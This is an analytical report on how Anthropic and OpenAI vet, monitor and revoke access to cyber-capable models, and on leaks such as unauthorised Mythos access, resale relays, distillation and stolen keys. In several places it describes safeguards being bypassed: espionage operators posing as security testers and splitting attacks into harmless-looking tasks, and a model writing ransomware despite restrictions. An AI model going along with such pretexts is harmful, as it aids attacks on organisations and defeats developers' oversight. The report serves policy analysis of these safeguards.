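| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
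| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations must attest that their staff use a second factor besides a password to log in, and that they replace their API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require login methods that resist phishing, and will stop allowing long-lived keys.

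Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack, either at a testing firm or on a red team, a group of employees who play the attacker against their own organisation. An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

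The fourteen-person firm that read a rival bidder's email for a property company could easily have met these requirements, including the one for two certified testers.

A company's own red team has to prove more, including that the company has a serious security programme. Evidence could be, for instance, an international security certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. The company must also name the team and its leader, give evidence of the testers' skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Government red teams answer the same questions except the one about the security programme. It is odd that they have less to prove, given that government customers misused Pegasus, though the reason may be innocent, since ministries don't publish annual reports for shareholders. However, Anthropic says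 that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

Applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks on staff, control the devices and accounts they use, and restrict outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access also requires a single managed login system and malware protection on every device. Its applicants must show that they are authorised to test the critical systems in question, and list what they couldn't do with Red Team Access. An organisation doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government.

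The caps of 75 and 25 are strict. Every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards them, and a customer that goes over loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. But a customer can add people from the team it named without applying again, so Anthropic vets the organisation and the organisation vets the people who use the model. The organisation's vetting can fail, as it presumably did at L3Harris, where Peter Williams sold the company's hacking tools to a Russian broker.

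At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and "any request with stated malicious intent". A customer can avoid the last rule by not stating its intent. Anthropic's general usage policy and its safeguards in other fields still apply, so a security tester who passes these checks gets no extra help with dangerous biology.

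### Working for clients

Approval normally covers only a customer's own systems. A testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the model for clients, and a further one for each new service or product. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products that run the model in the background, but not yet any product that lets outsiders type instructions to the model.

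This second review deals with diversion better than with misuse. The firm explains how its service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off. Anthropic's list of what to prepare doesn't include the clients' names or their permission for the tests, so the firm could describe its service accurately, get approval, and then accept the property company as a client.

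Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 without joining the programme. The model scans their code for flaws and suggests fixes, but they can't give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a user who can receive only a patch can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. That is probably right, though a suggested patch shows a skilled attacker where the flaw is. If the code is open source, the same flaw exists on other people's computers until they install the fix.

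Customers who use Claude through Google, Amazon or Microsoft still go through Anthropic's vetting. They must link their cloud account to Anthropic and apply there.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI reorganised its programme on 10 August 2026 under the name Daybreak. The lower tier, Blue, removes some of the external filters from general-purpose models. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for hacking tasks and that refuse much less often.

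The tiers differ greatly in how much they help with the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%. A customer wrongly approved for Red therefore gains far more help with this kind of work than one wrongly approved for Blue.

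Lower-tier approval still matters for less extreme requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary model refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw, but the same model wrote it for an approved user. When the user then asked it to attack a live server, it declined, but the specialised model built the attack. The request, as OpenAI prints it, names the server but includes no evidence that its owner had agreed.

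Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few have access to Red as an exception. Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan. The verification company Persona handles the identity checks, which include a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

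Members must also register a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a credential nobody can copy, though they can still log in by another approved method. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. The company checks each key's model at registration, and its troubleshooting guide names two models it refuses. A member who switches off the required security settings can lose approval. These rules protect well against a thief who steals a researcher's password.

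Organisations fill in a form about themselves and the work they plan. Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC, and OpenAI itself checks eligibility and suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI doesn't explain there what its checks involve, but it lists the factors as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Red customers must have a single managed login system. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and by default its API works only from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

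OpenAI has also narrowed what Blue covers as its models have improved. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer, stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards unless the customer has Red.

OpenAI's contract for organisations is strict for a software subscription. Customers warrant that their answers are true and promise to report any change. If a third party makes OpenAI pay for a customer's misuse, the customer must reimburse it, and the usual limit on the customer's liability does not apply. Under special terms for governments, they may use the models only for defensive work on an approved mission and may not carry out offensive operations or break into systems without authorisation. Those terms would have barred Poland's anti-corruption bureau from using the models for the kind of work it bought Pegasus to do, even against a real criminal.

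Like Anthropic, OpenAI bars ordinary members from using their access for clients. It has a separate partner programme for security firms, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes as a way to reach more defenders through products they already use. Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike are among the companies that can build the models into their services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

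### What each check tests

The requirements look thorough when a company lists them together. Sorting them by the four questions a vetter can ask gives a less even picture:

| Requirement | Who asks for it | What it tests | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID | Both, from individuals | Identity | Independent check |
| Company registration details | Both, from organisations | Identity | Independent check |
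| Accreditation, certificates or credit for finding a flaw | Anthropic, Red Team | Identity, and skill | Independent check if a public register exists |
| Redacted contract, test report or client reference | Anthropic, from smaller testing firms | Authority for past work | Applicant's own document |
| Confirmation that someone approves each test | Anthropic, from in-house and government red teams | Authority | Applicant's statement |
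| Promise to test only systems the customer owns or may test | OpenAI | Authority | Applicant's statement |
| Permission to test critical systems | Anthropic, Specialized | Authority | In-depth review with the US government |
| Hardware security key | OpenAI, from individuals | Security | Automatic check |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | Anthropic | Security | Applicant's statement, and software enforces it in the developer console |
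| Approved network addresses | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Cyber | Security | OpenAI verifies the setup |
| Background checks and company-controlled devices | Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized | Security | Applicant's statement |
| Description of planned work | Both | Intended use | Applicant's statement |
| Agreement to the prohibited uses | Both | Intended use | Applicant's statement |

Independent checks mostly cover identity and the parts of security that a computer can test. Both companies rely on applicants to tell them how they intend to use the model, unless OpenAI's undisclosed suitability checks go further. As with NSO's contract, a signed statement is mostly useful later, as grounds for ending access.

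The evidence that an applicant is authorized to test a target is also weaker than it appears. A redacted contract shows only that someone once gave the firm permission to test something. If the client's name is redacted, Anthropic can't ask the client to confirm it. Approval of a test "in advance" means little if the person approving it works for the applicant and the target belongs to someone else.

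Much of the Red Team evidence measures skill. This is reasonable, since an incompetent tester can do damage by accident and an applicant with ten years of published research is unlikely to have faked their career. But people who write exploits for spyware vendors are also skilled, and some could produce the same certificates.

OpenAI has tried to build limits on testers' authority into the model itself. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should help keep an honest tester's model out of neighbouring networks, but a dishonest tester can include those networks in the scope.

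### Mistakes in both directions

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks began reporting that their Blue access had disappeared. One had completed verification on 11 August, and another had been a member for more than a month. Their thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, includes a notice, apparently from OpenAI's staff, that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users".

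OpenAI has since confirmed that it fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told the account holders to apply again. It hasn't said what the fault was or how many people it affected.

The fault may have made the system lose track of valid approvals, in which case these were false refusals. Or the system may have been approving people without checking them properly, and OpenAI removed them when it found out. The second explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI could presumably have restored lost approvals itself, but instead it chose to review everyone under its current requirements.

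Some of those who reapplied failed. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes how someone who had been a member for more than a month followed OpenAI's instructions and learned that the account was now ineligible. Another user failed three times, and the system then allowed no more attempts. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Nobody has verified these reports, and people who don't qualify would complain too. But an honest researcher in this position can't find out which requirement caused the rejection.

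The security rules have also caused problems. According to the forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April had a work email address that couldn't use the required security settings, so OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a personal account. The member did so and passed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI then refused the application.

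In April, when Anthropic's programme had only one tier, its restrictions blocked too much in one case and too little in another. A professional red-team tester asked Claude about new settings in Git, a common tool for managing code, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request as dangerous. The tester applied to the programme and was approved within a few days. Claude then wrote ransomware, which the approval expressly excluded. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the tester's account, calls the verification process not "exactly robust".

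Approving this applicant was probably correct, since the tester seems to be a genuine professional who was checking the limits. The remaining safeguards failed afterwards. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the programme, so the episode is weak evidence about the present one.

Wrongful refusals also affect people who never apply. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that even approved customers should expect some blocks on permitted work. It also says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, although applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

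### How this compares with NSO's vetting

AI developers do better than NSO Group at security and at verifying the identity of individual users. NSO approved an agency, and the agency chose who operated the spyware. OpenAI checks each individual member's government ID and requires at least one hardware key on the account. The advantage is smaller when the customer is an organisation, because it still chooses its own users.

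The developers also have less reason than spyware companies to approve a doubtful applicant. NSO could earn millions of dollars a year from one customer, whereas an individual subscriber brings OpenAI very little revenue. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. Big companies are harder to turn down. Anthropic, for example, would find it awkward to refuse Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are Glasswing partners and also sell Claude through their clouds.

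On paper, NSO's procedure for vetting governments was stronger, because it rated each country and studied its surveillance law. OpenAI and Anthropic may do the same privately, but their published requirements include no country rating and nothing about who supervises a government applicant. Weak supervision was a warning sign in both Poland and Greece. OpenAI's ban on offensive operations by governments is a better rule than any in NSO's contract, but it works only if the government complies.

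NSO also published more about its decisions. It named the officers who approved sales and reported the share of opportunities it refused. The AI companies don't give refusal rates on their programme pages or explain there whether sales staff have a say. Without knowing how many applied and how many approved customers later broke the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a two-day review is efficient or careless.

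AI developers could improve most in how they check legal authority. NSO had to rely on a warrant it never saw, because the target of spyware can't give permission. When a company hires a penetration tester, the developer could ask for proof that the company agreed to the test. Firms that issue website security certificates already make applicants place a code on the site to show that they control it. A developer could require the same before its model attacks a live server. This wouldn't cover software that a customer downloads and tests offline, and an attacker who had already broken in could place the code. But the fourteen-person firm would have had to place the code on the rival bidder's mail server before the model would help it break in.

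## Has access to AI models already reached unapproved users?

Unapproved users have reached both restricted and ordinary AI models, though on very different scales. In the one well-documented case involving a restricted model, a handful of people in an online chat group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. Anyone in a supported country can pay to use Anthropic's ordinary models. China isn't a supported country, but people there buy access through a large network of unofficial servers, sometimes at a tenth of the official price.

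The risks also differ. Someone who gets into a restricted model gains hacking ability that the developer had decided not to sell to the public, while a student in Beijing with cheap access to an ordinary model gains only what a student in Paris can buy with a credit card. But unapproved access to ordinary models involves far more people and money, so it is a better test of how well identity checks and account bans stop determined buyers.

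Most of these incidents resemble a route by which hacking tools had already escaped their vendors:

| Incident | Kind of model | Nearest spyware route |
|---|---|---|
| The Mythos Preview group | Restricted | An insider, helped by a breach at another company |
| Attacks with stolen credentials | Ordinary | A breach |
| Resale to users in China | Ordinary | A reseller |
| Sales to Singapore subsidiaries | Ordinary | A subsidiary in another country |
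| MiniMax's resale service | Ordinary | A front company |
| Distillation through false accounts | Ordinary | Resellers for the access, with no close match for the copying |

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. The same day, a few members of a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models gained access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and an anonymous source. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This evidence makes it hard to doubt that unapproved users reached the model.

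The group needed a working login and the model's location. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). To find the model, the members used details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. The Next Web emphasizes this second step more and describes it as an educated guess based on how Anthropic had named the locations of other models. Even a correct guess presumably would not have let the group use the model without the contractor's access.

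The leak therefore had little to do with how Anthropic chose its customers. The contractor was a supplier, and none of the Glasswing partners seems to have done anything wrong. The closest spyware parallel is Peter Williams, who used his access at Trenchant to take its exploits, but the insider in the Anthropic leak worked for an outside company and apparently wasn't selling anything.

Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos regularly, though its source said they did not use it for cybersecurity. The members reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity, but SiliconANGLE reported that they avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If so, they expected Anthropic to notice a request for an exploit but not strangers using a contractor's login. They may have been right, because Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access and did not claim to have spotted it first.

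The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. There is no public confirmation of this.

Anthropic said the reported access came through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that vendor. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. The news site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

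The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, never had its files. That makes the incident less serious than the theft of Hacking Team's source code, because Anthropic could end the access. But the members could have kept any exploit they produced during those two weeks, and they wouldn't have needed much skill to produce one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

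The chat group had the model before CISA, the American agency that helps defend government networks, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. He offered no evidence for this, though it is fair to argue that a state could do what a chat group did.

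His point about numbers still applies. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members filled the top tier's quota of 25 users, about 5,000 people would have access, not counting contractors.

Some of the security rules the developers now impose on customers would have made this leak harder if the contractor had followed them. A hardware key is much harder to share than a password. A list of approved network addresses, which OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber, would have blocked the other members' own computers. An insider could still have let friends use the model through the contractor's machine.

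### What Anthropic found on its strongest models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, which was illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, so that case almost certainly involved Fable, which is open to the public. The report therefore seems to contain no case of misuse of a model that only approved customers could use.

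This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that vetting works. Until October, most approved customers were large companies and operators of critical systems that Anthropic had picked by hand. A low rate of misuse by Apple and JPMorganChase is weak evidence of what smaller testing firms will do.

The result for Fable is more informative because many more people could use it. But Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking requests than Anthropic's older models, so an absence of misuse is evidence that the safeguards work, not that Anthropic chose its customers well.

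Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it did not publish a full count. It could include only misuse it had detected. The chat group used Mythos Preview in the same months, which is consistent with the September statement only because using a model without permission is different from using it for an attack.

### The resale market for ordinary models

Chinese developers use the term "transfer station" for an unofficial relay server that sits outside China and pools many accounts at American AI companies. The relay forwards each customer's request through one of those accounts and passes back the answer, so the AI company sees the relay and not the person using it. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

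The trade in access to AI models is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to models including Claude and ChatGPT. Such sellers advertise on ordinary shopping and messaging platforms.

According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), few businesses run the whole resale chain. Some register or buy accounts in bulk, others supply the phone numbers needed for sign-up checks, and relay operators rent access to users or smaller resellers. A ban may close one operator's accounts without affecting the people who supplied them. The spyware trade also divides work among brokers and intermediaries, but a relay can serve anybody with a phone, whereas a spyware broker might have only a few governments as customers.

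Qian found discounts of 70–90%, and the identity-management company Okta found one service charging 5–15% of the official price, depending on the model. Sellers can charge so little partly because cloud companies give new customers free credit, which fraudsters collect repeatedly through fake sign-ups. Sellers also split flat-rate subscriptions among several users or resell unused allowances. Stolen payment cards provide accounts at almost no cost, though Qian couldn't establish how large a share they supply. Willison (2026) adds that some relays get free answers by sending requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots.

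Some relay services also cut costs by substituting other models for the ones they advertise. German researchers whom Qian cites tested 17 services and found that many did this. Models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84%. Some buyers therefore never reached the model they paid for, so the size of the market overstates how much access unapproved users have gained.

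The lowest and highest published counts of the relays both come from the security company Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 in an eight-day scan and later counted more than 80,000 in total (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The increase may reflect further searching as well as new relays, so it doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

Neither figure is a count of people. In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, about 13 per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve about a million addresses. But this group may have been unusually busy, and an address can belong to one person or a whole office. Two services that Okta examined had fewer than 1,000 users each.

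Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests. Legitimate coding might produce a similar ratio, because a programmer's AI agent sends long files and gets back short edits.

Okta saw these services selling only ordinary Claude models, such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. That fits Anthropic's finding that misuse has been concentrated on its ordinary models. But the same suppliers could try to obtain restricted access, especially at the lower tiers that accept individuals.

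Those tiers rely partly on photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Anthropic began asking some ordinary users for both in April 2026. Qian reports that account suppliers have responded by using AI-generated documents or paying people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. In an earlier market for biometric data, sellers charged less than $30 for scans of real people's irises. Some of Qian's evidence comes from informal conversations, but the report is plausible because the person in the selfie is real and the document may be too. The check confirms that person's identity but doesn't show who will use the account.

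Hardware-backed login may hold up better. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it has not seen them in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. Okta sells products that support passkeys, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. Fraudsters may also have avoided passkeys only because most AI services don't yet require them.

### What buyers do with resold access

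Most buyers probably want cheap help with programming. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among them. But MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that relays also make malicious activity hard to detect by mixing traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms. The entry lists hacking operations and targeted phishing among the possible uses.

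Anthropic found one app studio that used China-based resellers to run a network of fake dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio had told these people they were talking to humans. Another account appeared to belong to one customer but was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. The research had a plausible medical purpose, but Anthropic had only the relay's randomly generated email address and could hardly judge the applicant from that.

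### Stolen credentials

Some attackers steal a customer's API key instead of buying access from a reseller. The attacker's requests then look to the developer like those of a legitimate customer, whose identity it may have checked correctly.

Unapproved users have gained access to AI models with stolen keys, according to Anthropic's account of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. During several intrusions, they took victims' keys to ordinary AI models from the victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company for weaknesses.

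More keys will probably leak as companies build AI into their own systems. Microsoft (2026) examined three compromised AI systems and warned that such systems can hold model-provider keys and other valuable credentials.

The spyware parallel is the breach of Hacking Team, but a stolen key is less valuable than stolen source code because the developer or customer can cancel the key. The key lifetime limit in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have ended the thieves' access through the ShinyHunters key within a week, unless they could still get into the place where the company stored its new key.

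### Singapore subsidiaries and a shell company

The sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are a borderline case, because OpenAI and Google had accepted the subsidiaries as customers. The sales were legal and involved ordinary services. According to the Atlantic Council, Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong to use its services as long as they don't distil its models. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections.

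In September 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter rule than OpenAI's, excluding any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. OpenAI could therefore approve a Singapore subsidiary of such a company that Anthropic would have to refuse.

It is also unclear how much the parent companies gained. A subsidiary's account gives its parent a way to reach the model, but it doesn't show that anyone in China did so. OpenAI suspended API users connected with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation, which gives the concern some basis, though those users may not have been the Singapore company.

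The closest parallel in the spyware industry is QuaDream's foreign subsidiary. Ownership checks can identify a subsidiary that carries its parent's name and can sometimes trace one that doesn't.

Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a resale service through a shell company that has no obvious connection to MiniMax and doesn't disclose who owns it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges with American models as training data. That inference is reasonable, because a Chinese developer would normally want to promote its own models, though MiniMax might also have wanted the resale income.

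### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation needs a large supply of a stronger model's answers, and relays can provide it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one network alone had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, including MiniMax, and says all of them targeted generally available models. It gives counts for five:

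| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, over ten days |
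| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

An exchange is a request and its answer. The totals cover periods too different in length for a simple ranking. For example, Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high.

The September count of 151 million Alibaba exchanges is also much larger than the figure Anthropic gave in June 2026. In a letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, the Atlantic Council reports. The later count runs to the end of July, after Anthropic sent the letter. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so ten days at that rate would have matched the June total. The account numbers are harder to compare because the September report gives no overall total, only a description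 of one pool and the 3,500 or more accounts active at the peak.

The developers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. Claude normally shows at most a summary of these steps, which makes its answers less useful for training. Anthropic says several companies found ways to extract the reasoning anyway, and that Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models.

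Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some for training. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests from somebody working with data from a Russian defence agency. These people used an American model without trying to, and probably without knowing it. No spyware vendor seems to have had a customer who used its product in this way.

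Chinese developers told Qian that some relays made their real profit by selling customers' logs, but as of the spring she couldn't verify that operators were doing this systematically. SenseTime's purchases of recorded exchanges from outside data vendors help settle the question by showing that at least one AI developer was a buyer.

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which also wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. It says it is highly confident in its attributions, and Team Cymru's scans independently confirm that the relays exist. The totals for each company are probably less certain, because one network could serve several developers at once. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

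The copying has no close match in the spyware record. Attackers who capture and reuse an exploit, as may have happened in the attacks on Mongolian websites, get only that exploit. A developer with enough of Claude's answers can improve a model across many kinds of task. Anthropic says its own research found that the gains can include dangerous abilities that the copied exchanges barely mention. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the developer's model.

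Zhipu targeted hacking ability directly. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to collect Fable's answers to security challenges, but Anthropic says Fable's safeguards hampered the attempt and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its staff switched to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic's safeguards seem to have protected Fable, but they also drove much of the campaign to a competitor.

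## Does hosting the model make auditing and revocation work?

Anthropic could count Zhipu's exchanges with Claude because the model runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. This control is the best reason to expect AI developers to audit and cut off customers more effectively than spyware vendors did. Every request goes through those servers, where the developer can scan, store or refuse it, whereas NSO Group had to ask a suspected agency to hand over its log. A developer can also end a customer's access at once by closing the account, or withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under pressure from the US government.

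So far, hosting seems to have helped a good deal with finding misuse and much less with undoing it.

### One request, from login to ban

Suppose the fourteen-person testing firm has Red Team Access, and one of its testers asks Claude to write an exploit for the login page of a mail server. The system first checks that an administrator has switched on the tier for the tester's workspace and that the workspace has the security settings the tier requires. If either check fails, the ordinary safeguards apply.

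A safeguard classifier then scans the request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic's most capable models block some activity outright, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Red Team Access permits writing exploits, so the classifier should let the approved tester continue, though the model may still refuse.

Anthropic stores the request and the answer. If an automated system flags them, a person can review the flag, check the account's other requests, and search for other accounts that seem to belong to the same user. Anthropic can then restrict or end the customer's access, which its terms allow whenever it sees activity that violates its policies.

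If the mail server belongs to the rival bidder, the log may well contain its address, which is more than NSO normally saw when an agency chose a target. But the tier permits exploits, and Anthropic has no list of the systems the firm has permission to test. A reviewer would see the same request an honest tester would make for a client, so the reviewer could ask to see the contract but would have no particular reason to.

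### When the developer has no log

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still scan the text as it passes through. But if a customer comes under suspicion a month later, the developer can't read its past requests.

Customers have legitimate reasons for wanting this. A penetration tester's conversations with a model can reveal unpatched vulnerabilities in a client's network, and someone who broke into the developer's archive could get this information about many networks at once.

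Anthropic exempts organisations from the Cyber Verification Program's data retention requirement if they already have permission to use Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention. The exemption covers all the programme's models but only internal work, so a security company that builds one of the permitted defensive products for its clients has to keep retention on.

The programme's public page doesn't explain who qualifies for an exemption or how many organisations have one. The exempt organisations may be large companies that are very unlikely to attack anyone, but one of their employees could still misuse the model, just as Peter Williams stole exploits from an employer with an excellent reputation. Anthropic would have no text to review and would depend on the employer's own records.

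OpenAI warns that it may limit such customers' access to its more permissive models. This gives OpenAI more discretion than Anthropic has under its rule, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell which customers work without a log.

Anthropic is also preparing an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. This is closer to the spyware industry's arrangement, in which the customer held the log. Its value for auditing will depend on whether the customer can delete or withhold anything. Paragon's Italian customers couldn't delete their logs, but Paragon couldn't inspect the logs without Italy's consent. The programme page doesn't explain what Anthropic will be able to read.

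Cloud platforms complicate matters further, because the developer sees only what the platform passes on. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support it. For now, the programme on Bedrock is therefore open only to organisations with a retention exemption. That restriction makes sense because these organisations may have no stored text for a person to review, but it leaves Anthropic with the least oversight of the programme's customers on Bedrock.

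### How quickly did Anthropic find misuse?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and the people running the campaign mostly chose targets and approved the next step.

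They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless one at a time. This let them launch the campaign before the sustained activity triggered detection.

Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, so some may have stayed active for more than a week after it discovered the campaign. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the full delay is unknown.

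The campaign is a good argument for customer vetting. In 2025 the attackers only had to tell the model that they were security testers. Someone who wants comparable help from a Mythos model now has to give Anthropic some evidence for that claim, though a state willing to set up a real testing company could probably produce it.

A second espionage operation, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, was even more automated. A Russian-speaking operator attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The operator also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days using Claude to work out how it was built.

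Anthropic's attribution is consistent with reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) identifies Midnight Blizzard as APT29, the group Google had linked to the attacks on Mongolian government websites.

One component of the Russian operation reportedly ran for 130 days. Anthropic may have noticed the operation sooner than that, because software built with Claude can keep running without it. Anthropic's case study doesn't date the bans or the start of the operation.

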